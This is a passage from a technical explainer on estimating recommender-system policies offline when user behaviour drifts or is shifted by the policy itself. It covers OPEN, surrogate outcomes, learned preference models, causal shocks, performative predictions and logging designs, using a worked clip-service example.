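Their remedy is to rely more on recent records. A sliding window uses only the last $\tau$ steps, which reduces the limit to $k(\tau-1)/2$, or about 0.2 points for a ten-day window. An alternative keeps all the records but reduces each one's weight exponentially with age. Both methods effectively use less data, so the estimates are noisier. Jagerman and colleagues choose the window by estimating $k$ from how quickly a moving average has been changing, then balancing bias against variance.

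They tested these estimators on data from the music site Last.fm and the bookmarking site Delicious. For each dataset, they sorted real users into ten groups and created one artificial user whose tastes moved from those of one group to those of the next. When tastes changed gradually on the Last.fm data, standard IPS had a mean squared error of 0.0060, compared with 0.0015 for the version with exponential weights. Standard IPS did slightly better when tastes stayed fixed (0.0012 against 0.0014), because discarding old records then only loses information.

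Recent records aren't ideal for forecasting next December if last December is also in the log. The method that Shimizu and colleagues published in 2025 lets the analyst choose a time feature $\phi(t)$, such as the day of the week or the season, and gives extra weight to records that share this feature with the future date $t'$:

$$\frac{\mathbf 1\{\phi(t_i)=\phi(t')\}}{p(\phi(t'))}\cdot\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i,t')}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i,t_i)}$$

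Here $p(\phi(t'))$ is the share of the log with that feature. To forecast a Saturday from a log with equal numbers of entries each day, the analyst uses only past Saturdays and multiplies their importance weights by seven. The analyst combines these weights with a reward model, as in the doubly robust estimator, to account for differences between Saturdays. Shimizu and colleagues prove that the remaining bias comes only from those differences that the model does not predict.

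In simulations with a year of records and eight repeating seasons, their estimator tracked the next year's values much more closely than standard methods did. When the seasons explained little of the variation in rewards, it did about as well as the others. They also used the method to train a recommender on a month of data from Kuaishou, and estimated that its average watch ratio (viewing time divided by the clip's length) in the following month would be 1.67, compared with 1.48 for the best of the standard methods. Nobody deployed these recommenders, so both figures are off-policy estimates from the second month's log. The results also varied a good deal between training runs, with standard deviations of 0.63 and 0.31.

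Neither method corrects for a policy-induced shift, because both treat change as depending only on the date. In the formulas of Shimizu and colleagues, the expected reward depends on the situation, the time and the item, but not on which policy has been running. Last Saturday's viewers had been watching the old policy's mix of clips, while next month's will have been watching only B. Adding each user's history to the situation $x$ doesn't solve this, because the method assumes that the mix of histories depends only on the date, when next month's mix depends on the policy. A sliding window has the same limitation, because even an accurate one describes how people respond after the latest week under the old policy.

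Other methods for changing environments make this assumption explicit. In *Non-Stationary Off-Policy Optimization*, Hong, Kveton and colleagues (2021) divide a log into periods with different hidden states, such as times when people mostly want news and times when they mostly want to shop. They can detect a switch by comparing average rewards before and after each moment. They assume that the system's actions don't affect the hidden state, which would exclude the changes in taste, interest and attention that a month of B might cause.

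### OPEN and the robot that wears itself out

Chandak and colleagues' estimator, OPEN (off-policy evaluation for non-stationary domains), allows the system's actions to cause the change. They explain it with a robot that performs one task a day, either by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors, which reduces the next day's reward for both walking and running.

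Suppose each day a robot runs reduces all its later rewards by 1%. On any given day, running earns 25% more than walking. But after 48 days, a robot that always ran has earned 382.7 in total and one that always walked has earned 384, and the gap keeps growing. A method that treats the decline as passive would recommend running every day, since it would attribute the motor wear to the passage of time.

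OPEN divides the record into episodes, such as days. Let $M_i$ be the condition of the environment in episode $i$, including everything hidden, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the reward that policy $\pi$ would earn on average in that condition. The central assumption is that, for any policy $\pi'$ that actually runs in episode $i$,

$$\Pr\big(J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid M_i;\,\pi'\big)=\Pr\big(J_{i+1}(\pi)\mid J_i(\pi);\,\pi'\big)$$

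This means that we need only $\pi$'s current performance and the policy running in between to predict its next performance. It also means that performance can rise or fall, but the rule for how it changes stays fixed, which Chandak and colleagues call higher-order stationarity. The robot satisfies the assumption because we can tell how worn its motors are from its current reward for running, and another day of running always lowers that reward by 1%.

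The estimator works as follows.

1. For each past episode, it uses importance weights to estimate what the target policy would have earned. If the weight is $\rho_i$ and the observed reward is $G_i$, the simplest estimate is $\hat J_i(\pi)=\rho_i G_i$.
2. It uses the weights a second time to estimate how that performance would have changed if the target policy had been running. The quantity $\rho_i\,\hat J_{i+1}(\pi)$, which equals $\rho_i\rho_{i+1}G_{i+1}$, has the right average.
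3. It fits a function that predicts each episode's performance from the one before, then applies it repeatedly to forecast future episodes.

The second use of the weights distinguishes OPEN from methods for passive drift. Suppose the robot ran on a random 20% of days in the log, and the target policy makes it run every day. The reward for running fell by only about 0.2% a day in the log, because the robot mostly walked. If this trend continues for 200 days, the average reward is 82% of the level at the end of the log. With double weighting, only pairs of consecutive running days count, each with a weight of 5 × 5 = 25. In these pairs, the second reward is 1% below the first. A 1% daily loss over 200 days gives an average of 43%, which is correct.

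OPEN also avoids much of the variance of whole-trajectory weighting, because it multiplies the weights of two neighbouring episodes instead of all of them. It can forecast beyond the end of the log as well. It can do both because, under its central assumption, one short step is representative of every later step.

The regression in step 3 should predict $J_{i+1}(\pi)$ from $J_i(\pi)$, but the analyst has only the estimate $\hat J_i(\pi)$, which importance weighting makes very noisy. Noise in the target averages out, but noise in the input pulls the fitted slope towards zero. If the input noise is unrelated to the target and has four times the mean square of the true performance, a true slope of 0.99 shrinks to about 0.20, however long the log is, and the forecast would show the robot losing about 80% of its performance every day.

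OPEN deals with this by using an instrumental variable, a quantity that is correlated with the true input but not with the noise in it. The previous episode's estimate, $\hat J_{i-1}(\pi)$, can serve as the instrument. It is correlated with $J_i(\pi)$ because performance usually persists from one episode to the next, and Chandak and colleagues prove that it is uncorrelated with the error in $\hat J_i(\pi)$. The first stage of the regression predicts $\hat J_i(\pi)$ from the earlier estimate, which gives a smoothed version $\bar J_i$. The second stage predicts the doubly weighted quantity from $\bar J_i$. If both relationships are linear, the estimated slope converges to the true one as the number of episodes grows.

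Chandak and colleagues found the single previous estimate too noisy to be a good instrument. They combined the raw rewards with a more stable weighted estimate and used the past 400 episodes. They applied the importance weights to the regression's squared errors instead of the rewards, which reduces the variance.

### How OPEN did against other methods

Chandak and colleagues tested OPEN in four simulated environments: the robot, a car that must climb a hill, a diabetes patient, and a fleet of air ambulances in a conflict zone. The car's engine weakens the harder it drives, and the patient's body changes for external reasons. In the ambulance simulation, the rate of urgent calls rises and falls by itself, while each ambulance slows down the more the controller uses it. The methods used 2,000 episodes collected under a logging policy to forecast the next 200 under a different policy. The researchers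 repeated each test 30 times at several speeds of change.

A standard weighted estimator that ignores change became more biased as the speed of change increased. Prognosticator, an earlier method that estimates the target policy's past performance and extends its trend, did better but still poorly compared with OPEN. OPEN also did better than Prognosticator on the diabetes simulation, where all the change was passive and double weighting was unnecessary. Chandak and colleagues attribute this to Prognosticator's sensitivity to its settings, since the wave-shaped curves it fits to past performance extrapolate badly.

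When the environment changed quickly, OPEN's forecasts sometimes had such high variance that their mean squared error was high. OPEN also produces a single number with no confidence interval, and its developers write that using it unmodified where safety is critical "would be irresponsible". The four tests show that it can separate the two kinds of change when the environment has a suitable structure, but none of them involved a recommender, so they don't show whether users have that structure.

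### A user who flips without warning

OPEN's forecast is wrong under both accounts in which users change after five days of B. Suppose we apply OPEN to the original four-day log, treating each day as an episode. The B-every-day policy would have received 0.32 clicks on each of those days, whichever account is true. OPEN therefore extrapolates 0.32 clicks a day and forecasts 9.6 for the month, as the one-step methods did. The true total is 16.6 under the conversion account and 4.1 under the fatigue account.

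The central assumption fails here because the same performance can be followed by different values. A performance of 0.32 is followed by 0.32 after a user's second B in a row, but by 0.60 or 0.10 after the fifth. Chandak and colleagues allow the prediction to use several past episodes, which helps when performance follows a wave and the analyst needs to know whether it is rising or falling. But until the flip, the B-every-day policy's performance is 0.32 every day, whether the user has just seen five Bs or has seen only A, so the analyst couldn't distinguish these users using any number of earlier values.

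They illustrate the same problem with an industrial motor that deteriorates for a long time without losing output and then breaks. In that case, they write, past performance may not be enough to predict what comes next.

The ten-day log would barely help OPEN either, although it contains some people who crossed the threshold. OPEN would use the pairs of consecutive B days, and the first day completes a user's first run of five in fewer than one in a thousand of these pairs. The fitted rule would therefore predict almost no change from one day to the next, while under the target policy every user changes after day five. State weighting recovered the right answer from the same log because the analyst had set it up to count runs.

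OPEN is better suited to gradual change, in which each showing has about the same effect as the one before. The decline in readiness to click that Google measured might qualify, since it followed roughly the same exponential curve in ten experiments. On such a curve, the gap between the current value and the final one shrinks by a fixed fraction in each period, so the next value depends linearly on the current one. But the decline took months, and an analyst with a two-week log would have to estimate the curve from its first small part.

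### Short-term signals in place of long-term outcomes

Companies often avoid long trajectories by choosing an outcome they can measure sooner. A company interested in clicks over a month might measure only the first three days and use old records to predict the rest. The importance weights then cover only three days, so the weight for a run of Bs in the 20% log is 125 instead of 9.8 million.

Let $S$ be the short-term signal, which statisticians call a surrogate, and $Y$ the long-term outcome. The forecast is

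$$\hat V_{\text{long}}(\pi)=\sum_s P_\pi(S=s)\;\mathbb E_{\text{old}}[Y\mid S=s]$$

The first factor is how often the target policy would produce each value of the signal, which the service can estimate from a short log or a short live test. The service can estimate the second factor from data on users it has already followed for longer.

Suppose that, under the old policy, users who click at least once in their first three days make 9 clicks in the rest of the month, and the others make 6. If 70% of users click early, the average is 8.1. If a new policy raises this share to 80%, the forecast is 8.4.

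The forecast assumes that people with the same early signal have the same average outcome under either policy. This is true only if the signal captures all of the policy's effects on the long-term outcome, and the relation between signal and outcome stays as it was in the old records. If the new policy gets its extra early clicks with startling opening shots, the people who click may soon learn to ignore such openings. They would then have a loyal user's early signal without the later behaviour.

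This is a version of line 3 in the proof for inverse propensity scoring, with a month's clicks in place of a single response. The clip service's three accounts violate it. Clicks in the first five days of B have the same distribution under all three, so no signal based on those clicks can predict the month's total. Real signals can also mislead, as the same-day signal at Thumbtack did.

Using a delayed outcome as the reward for each recommendation doesn't necessarily capture the effects of a sequence of recommendations. Deffayet and colleagues distinguish between whether a product satisfied its buyer over its lifetime and whether a series of recommendations was varied enough to prevent boredom. A service could measure lifetime satisfaction perfectly for every product and still recommend a tedious series of satisfying products.

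A signal is more credible if earlier experiments have shown that it predicts the long-term effects of changing the policy, not just which users will click more. Google's experiments showed this for ad quality by linking it to users' later readiness to click. Ad quality is therefore a reasonable early indicator of how users will respond, months later, to a new change in the number or ranking of ads. The clip service has no such experiments, and having a billion clicks from the first three days wouldn't make those clicks a reliable indicator.

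## Assumptions and data that can reveal the shift

OPEN extracts more information from a log by assuming that performance changes according to a fixed rule. Other methods instead make assumptions about outside events, how people choose, or how a platform makes its predictions.

### Learning how preferences change

To study induced preference shifts, Carroll and colleagues train a user model on past interactions and then test a new policy on simulated users. At each step the recommender shows a list of items $s_t$ and the user picks one, $x_t$. The vector $u_t$ represents the user's preferences, and an item is worth $u_t^\top x_t$ to that user. Preferences are part of a larger internal state $z_t$, which includes anything else that affects later behaviour, such as what the user expects the recommender to show. The next state depends on the current state and the list, with probabilities $P(z_{t+1}\mid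 z_t,s_t)$. The analyst doesn't know these probabilities, and the log contains only lists and choices.

The analyst does have to know how preferences lead to choices. Carroll and colleagues assume that

$$P(x_t=x\mid s_t,u_t)\ \propto\ P(s_t=x)\,e^{\beta\,x^\top u_t}$$

Here $P(s_t=x)$ is how common the item is on the list, and $\beta$ is how consistently the user picks what they value. If $\beta=0$, the user picks at random.

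The method then works as follows.

1. A neural network reads a user's history and outputs a probability distribution over the user's next preferences.
2. The choice model converts this distribution into a probability for each item on the next list.
3. Training adjusts the network until the choices that users actually made have high probability.
4. To forecast a new policy, the analyst lets it produce a list, simulates a choice, adds both to the history as if they had happened, and repeats.

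The assumption about choices matters because we can't estimate $\beta$ and the preferences separately from the log alone. Suppose a service offers a user one A clip and one B clip, and the user picks B 73% of the time. A month later, the same user picks B 88% of the time. Under the formula, $\beta$ times the difference in value between the clips has gone from 1 to 2. The user may like B more than before, or may have the same tastes and choose more consistently.

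Carroll and colleagues argue that some assumption of this kind is almost unavoidable, because without one the network would have to learn from choices alone both how preferences change and how they produce choices. When they tested the method with a wrong choice model, it still estimated preferences about as well as an analyst who knew the true rules of change, but the wrong model predicted choices less accurately for users outside the training data. A service could therefore detect some mistakes by comparing predicted choices with actual ones, but not a mistake that leaves the predictions unchanged, as in the example of A and B.

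### What the learned model missed

All the users in the study were simulated, because the researchers needed to know their true preferences. The simulation followed an economic model in which people gradually adopt tastes they expect the recommender to satisfy, while giving some weight to what they like now. Users with certain preferences also chose more consistently, so a recommender could earn more by moving people toward those preferences. The log had 10,000 ten-step trajectories, collected under a mixture of policies. The researchers trained the network on 7,500 of them.

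The researchers then compared recommenders that maximised engagement over the long run with short-sighted ones that maximised it at each step. They judged the resulting changes in preference against two reference points, which they call safe shifts. One is the user's initial preferences. The other is the preferences the user would have developed with a random recommender, as a stand-in for having no recommender. They scored the items each user picked against the user's preferences at the time and against both sets of reference preferences. They also trained penalised recommenders to maximise the sum of all three scores.

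The true scores below are for recommenders that trained directly on the simulated users.

| Recommender | By preferences at the time | By initial preferences | By preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender got the most engagement, but the items its users picked had about zero value under their initial preferences. The penalised version got about 30% less engagement and scored far better on the other two measures, which is not surprising because it was trained on them. Comparing the two unpenalised recommenders is more informative, because neither was trained on the reference preferences and the long-run one scored much worse under them.

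A real service could only estimate these scores with the learned model. The model overestimated the long-run recommender's score by initial preferences (1.28 instead of −0.08) and by preferences under random recommendations (2.05 instead of −1.09), and it underestimated engagement (5.58 instead of 7.49). It therefore understated the harm, but it still correctly ranked the penalised version higher on both reference measures and lower on engagement. It was less reliable for close comparisons and, for example, reversed the order of two penalised recommenders whose true totals were 16.05 and 15.52.

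Carroll and colleagues designed the simulation so that a long-run recommender would do better by changing users' preferences, which may not be true on every platform. They expect real people to change in more complicated ways, and think the method might need much more data, from more varied policies, to capture these changes. If an old policy has already pushed users towards an extreme, a forecast that starts from their current preferences may show little further change, so Carroll and colleagues propose estimating what each user preferred before the first recommendation and simulating the new policy from there.

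Trained only on the clip service's four-day log, the network could fit the steady, conversion and fatigue accounts equally well. Its predictions for a sixth B in a row would depend on how it happened to extrapolate. It might well keep predicting a click rate of 32%, which would again give 9.6 clicks a month. From a 30-day coin-toss log, the network could learn what happens after five Bs in a row, even if nobody programmed it to count runs.

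Even then, the penalised objective might not prevent the conversion, because showing B every day still scores higher than the four-and-one policy on both users' initial tastes and their tastes at the time. The gap between a policy's two scores is more useful here. If click rates stand in for preferences, the gap is 16.6 − 9.6 = 7 clicks for showing B every day and zero for the four-and-one policy. The gap of 7 would at least give the service a reason to ask whether users want the change.

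### Using events the platform didn't cause

An outside auditor may have records from only one policy and be unable to run experiments. *Causal Inference out of Control* (Cheng, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) shows how such an auditor could sometimes use events outside the platform instead. For example, a rise in the price of Bitcoin may lead people to watch more videos about cryptocurrency, whatever the platform has been recommending.

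Let $c_t$ be what a user consumes in period $t$ and $a_t$ what the platform recommends. The model is

$$
\begin{aligned}
c_t&=f(c_{t-1})+g(a_{t-1})+\xi_t\\
a_t&=h(c_t)+r(a_{t-1})
\end{aligned}
$$

The function $f$ describes how consumption persists on its own, and $g$ describes the effect of recommendations. The platform responds to recent consumption through $h$ and carries over some of its earlier recommendations through $r$. The term $\xi_t$ is the effect of outside events. The auditor wants to know the steerability of consumption, which is how much consumption would change if the platform recommended $a'$ instead of $a$. In this model, steerability equals $g(a')-g(a)$.

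When recommendations follow consumption, their effect is hard to separate from a lasting change in interest. Suppose a news story makes a user watch ten more minutes of B clips than usual on day one, and the platform adds one B recommendation for each extra minute. On day two, the user watches six extra minutes. 60% of the new interest may have lasted, with the recommendations having no effect. Or only 10% may have lasted, which accounts for one minute, and each of the ten recommendations added half a minute. Under either explanation, the day-two increase would be 60% of the day-one increase whatever the size of the shock, so data from more users with only a day-one shock wouldn't show which is right.

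A second shock on day two can reveal the shift in preferences. For example, the platform might also repeat half of the previous day's extra recommendations. We could then compare two users who each watch ten extra minutes on day two.

| | User with shocks on both days | User with a shock only on day two |
|---|---|---|
| Extra minutes on day one | 10 | 0 |
| Extra minutes on day two | 10 (6 carried over, 4 from the new shock) | 10 (all from the new shock) |
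| Extra recommendations on day two | 10 + 5 = 15 | 10 |
| Day three if recommendations have no effect | 6 | 6 |
| Day three if each adds half a minute | 8.5 | 6 |

The users have the same recent consumption but different recommendations, so the difference on day three measures the effect of the five additional recommendations. The shock on day one makes the recommendations vary, and the shock on day two breaks their link with current consumption.

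Cheng and colleagues prove that shocks in each of the two preceding periods are enough to identify steerability for any functions that meet their conditions. With fewer shocks, there are always starting conditions under which the data fit more than one value. But if all the relationships are linear, a single shock can be enough when the auditor follows users for longer. In the example, after a shock on day one alone, the user would watch 3.6 extra minutes on day three if recommendations had no effect, and 6.1 if each added half a minute.

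The theorem requires that a shock could move consumption to any level and that shocks are independent across periods. The platform must also be responsive, meaning that changes in consumption affect later recommendations in enough different ways. Formally, for every constant $k$, the function $r(h(c)+k)$ must be able to produce every possible set of recommendations, and its matrix of derivatives must have full rank. A platform that ignored its own previous recommendations would fail this condition, because both users in the table would get ten extra recommendations. An auditor who knew enough about the platform could check the condition, and the platform's choices don't have to be random.

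The rest of the model is harder to verify. It assumes that only the previous period matters, but listeners at Pandora took more than a year to adjust to a different number of ads. Cheng and colleagues suggest recording long-term habits as part of $c_t$, which helps if the auditor knows which habits to record. The model also adds the effects of recommendations and past consumption, so a given recommendation has the same effect on everybody. But in Dean and Morgenstern's model of taste formation, a clip attracts users who already like it and repels those who don't. Cheng and colleagues say their nonlinear results can extend beyond the additive case. A news story that runs all week is another problem, because its effects on different days aren't independent.

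One study tested the value of adjusting only for recent history, using American avocado sales from 2015 to 2018 and treating price as the recommendation. Adjusting only for the previous period's sales, it estimated that demand was about 17% higher at low prices than at high ones. When it adjusted for more past periods, some sales histories never occurred together with a high price, which left the estimate undefined. With nine past periods, such histories made up about 26% of the data. This gives an auditor a practical reason to ignore older history, but it doesn't show that older history is irrelevant. The study's check for bias compared each estimate with a benchmark that used the same number of past periods, so it couldn't detect an effect of anything earlier.

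A coin toss chose the recommendations in the clip service's log, so outside events never changed them. The platform is therefore not responsive, but the auditor doesn't need it to be, since the coin toss already separates recommendations from consumption. In the four-day log, yesterday's clip has no effect on today's clicks under any of the three accounts, so the auditor would estimate a steerability of zero. Since the equations are the same in every period, the auditor would again forecast 9.6 clicks from a month of B.

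### Recording the predictions

Some services display a prediction to the user, such as a "92% match" beside a film title, and many use predictions to decide how prominently to place an item. Either could change whether the user clicks. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, ask what an analyst can learn if the log records each prediction $\hat y$ together with the user's features $x$ and the outcome $y$. The analyst wants to know

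$$M(x,\hat y)=\mathbb E\big[Y\mid X=x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)\big]$$

where $\mathrm{do}(\hat Y=\hat y)$ means that someone sets the prediction to $\hat y$ instead of leaving it to the deployed model. This function stays the same when the model changes. An analyst who knew it could evaluate a new model offline by inserting the new model's predictions, and so account for the part of performative risk that comes from the predictions themselves.

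Recording predictions is not enough to reveal the shift if the old model always makes the same prediction for the same features. Suppose a service displays the model's prediction $\hat y$ as a match score next to each B clip. Let $x$ be the share of earlier B clips the user clicked on, and suppose the true click rate is $0.2x+0.5\hat y$. The old model predicts $\hat y=x$, so the log shows a click rate of $0.7x$. A new model would predict $\hat y=0.5x$. For a user with $x=0.6$, three explanations fit the old log equally well.

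| Explanation of the click rate | Under the old model ($\hat y=0.6$) | Under the new model ($\hat y=0.3$) |
|---|---|---|
| $0.2x+0.5\hat y$ (true) | 42% | 27% |
| $0.7x$ | 42% | 42% |
| $0.7\hat y$ | 42% | 21% |

An analyst who ignores predictions will use the explanation in the second row and overestimate this user's click rate by 15 percentage points. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that ignoring a linear effect of strength $\alpha$ raises the squared error by $\alpha^2$ times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. Here the increase is $0.5^2\times0.3^2=0.0225$, the square of the 15-point overestimate.

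They identify three situations in which the log can distinguish such explanations.

- **Random predictions.** If some users with $x=0.6$ see a score of 0.5 and others 0.7, their click rates will be 37% and 47%, so the score has an effect of 0.5 per unit. The log must also contain the predictions that the new model would make. Scores between 0.5 and 0.7 don't reveal the effect of a score of 0.3 unless the analyst assumes that the straight line continues.
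- **Predictions more complex than the outcome.** If the old model predicts $x^2$ and the analyst knows that interest affects clicks in a straight line, any curve in the click rate must come from the predictions. If interest itself has a curved effect, this reasoning gives the wrong answer.
- **Predictions with only a few values.** Suppose a badge appears when $x$ passes 0.5. Users at 0.49 and 0.51 are nearly identical, so a jump in clicks between them measures the badge's effect. To apply the result to users far from the cutoff, the analyst has to assume that the badge affects everyone equally.

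Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on Census income records, with a simulated effect of predictions on the outcome. When the old model was linear and always gave the same prediction for the same person, adding its predictions to the data worsened forecasts of outcomes under a new model. When any of the three conditions held, adding them made the forecasts about as accurate as those of a model trained on data from the new deployment. Even a little randomness in the predictions was enough. Real outcomes might not follow the simulation's simple rules.

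*Actions Have Consequences* (2026) also argues that analysts should intervene on the predictions to detect such effects, because otherwise the features that produced a prediction could explain the outcome instead. This can be costly. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues give the example of a lender, who would have to assign interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment.

The method assumes that a prediction affects only the person it is about, and that deploying a model doesn't change the mix of features. The first assumption rules out friends influencing each other, and the second rules out changes in users' histories, which is the main problem with a month of B. The clip service's coin toss didn't use predictions, but if the analyst treats the type of clip as the prediction, the method recovers the rates of 30% and 32% and the earlier forecast of 9.6 clicks. The method would be more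 useful if the service wanted to know whether adding match scores would change how people click.

### Better logs for one-step estimates can be worse for detecting shifts

On the four-day log, all three methods give 9.6 clicks or could give any value, so the service needs different data. Recent work on logging design concerns which items a platform should show to make later offline estimates more accurate. In a simulation with 10,000 items, Douglas and colleagues found that 1,000 records from a policy that favoured promising items gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 records from a uniform policy.

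If the analyst knows neither the target policy nor the rewards, uniform randomisation minimises the worst-case error. If the analyst knows both, the best logging policy shows each item with probability proportional to the target policy's probability of showing it times the square root of its expected reward. For several possible targets, Douglas and colleagues replace the target's probability with an average that gives extra weight to items some target would show often. Of the clip service's first two candidates, one alternates A and B and the other shows B every day. For these two, the design would show B on even days and choose between A and B with about equal probability on odd days.

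*Variance-Optimal Counterfactual Policy Design for Sample-Efficient Online A/B Testing* (2026) gives a rule for estimating the difference between two policies. The rule samples each item in proportion to how much the policies' probabilities of showing it differ, with more weight on items whose rewards are uncertain. Both of the service's candidate policies show B on even days, so the rule would give those days no weight. But under the conversion account, the shift would be obvious on day six, when users who have seen B every day click on 60% of B clips and users who have alternated click on 32%.

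Both designs are meant only to reduce noise when responses are fixed, and they do. The paper on variance-optimal design leaves repeated users to future work.

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, suggest logging at least one item that the user might have seen but didn't, along with its probability relative to the item shown. Suppose a recommender picks at random between a clip with a startling opening and one with a calm opening. Because chance decides which clip each user sees, a comparison weighted by the recorded odds measures the effect of startling openings on the users for whom the recommender considers such pairs, even if those users are unusual in ways that nobody has recorded. The estimate also includes the effects of anything else that tends to come with startling openings in that recommender's choices.

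This is an easy way to deal with hidden confounding, and it works even if every item is unique. However, each comparison concerns a single choice. An analyst could use the next week's clicks as the outcome to see whether one startling clip has a lasting effect, but that wouldn't show what a month of such clips does.

### Keeping each user's assignment fixed

The Kuaishou log that Gao and colleagues released shows the difference between randomising videos and randomising users. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Category Means Move* that the platform sometimes replaced one video in a user's list with a random one. Every user therefore still received mostly ordinary recommendations. The log also doesn't record which video was replaced, so an analyst can't use that video as the unexposed item in Athey and colleagues' method.

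Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary recommendations with random insertions for the same 12,472 users and 5,486 videos. The average watch ratio, capped at 1, was 0.336 for the ordinary recommendations and 0.133 for the insertions. They then estimated a correction for each category of video from nine days in April and applied it to the ordinary recommendations of early May. The average error was 0.025, compared with 0.053 when they used one correction for all categories. This suggests that the relation between the two kinds of data was fairly stable over those weeks. But Kuaishou served its ordinary recommendations throughout, so the result doesn't show that the correction would still work if the policy changed. The random insertions measure how people who are used to Kuaishou's recommender respond to an occasional random video, which may differ from how they would respond after a month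 of random videos.

To learn how long exposure affects users, a service has to keep some of them on the same policy for a long time. Suppose a change in taste requires 20 days of B in a row, and the service has 1,000 users.

| Logging design | Expected number who see B on each of the first 20 days |
|---|---|
| Coin toss every day | 0.001 |
| B on even days, coin toss on odd days | 1 |
| 50 random users get B every day, the rest a coin toss | 50 |

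In a 30-day run of the last design, the 50 users would see 500 B clips after day 20. They would click on about 160 of them under the steady account, 300 under the conversion account and 50 under the fatigue account. These counts differ enough that the service could easily tell which account was true. It needs no model of how preferences change, provided the test lasts as long as the period it wants to forecast.

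Several fixed groups would be better than one. If other users got B on 70% or 90% of days, the service could see whether the change depends on unbroken runs or on the total amount of B. A learned model of preferences would also have more varied histories to train on. Some groups could start when users first join, as at Pandora, and all groups could get the same policy at the end, as at Google.

The recommender should stay fixed too, or the log should record each version of the model and its estimates of users' interests. Otherwise an analyst might mistake what the recommender has learned about users for a change in their tastes. Luo and colleagues faced this problem with the celebrity reminders. They expect such learning to matter more where the recommender's earlier estimates were less accurate.

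Fixed assignment has drawbacks that a better estimator would avoid. If the conversion account is true, the experiment may make 50 people stop liking A. The service could ask for consent and set rules for stopping early, although people who consent may differ from those who don't. A group of 50 also misses the effects of creators and beliefs, as the 1% test did. Records from periods when the whole service ran different policies would include these effects, but also any passive drift between the periods.

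### Asking users what they want

Even a log with long fixed assignments contains only behaviour, but surveys can supply some evidence of preferences. The service could ask a random sample of each group to rate the same set of clips before, during and after the test. It could also let them choose from an identical list. Ratings would help with the ambiguity in the choice model, because someone who now picks B more consistently but rates A and B as before may not have changed their tastes. People may not report their preferences accurately. Being asked about them could also change how people behave, so the service should leave another random sample unsurveyed and compare its clicks with those of the surveyed users.

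To find out whether a shift is manipulative in the sense used here, the service would also have to describe the possible change to users before assigning them to B and ask whether they would want it. Asking afterwards is less reliable because someone who has already come to love B may be glad of the change, even if they would have refused it a month earlier.
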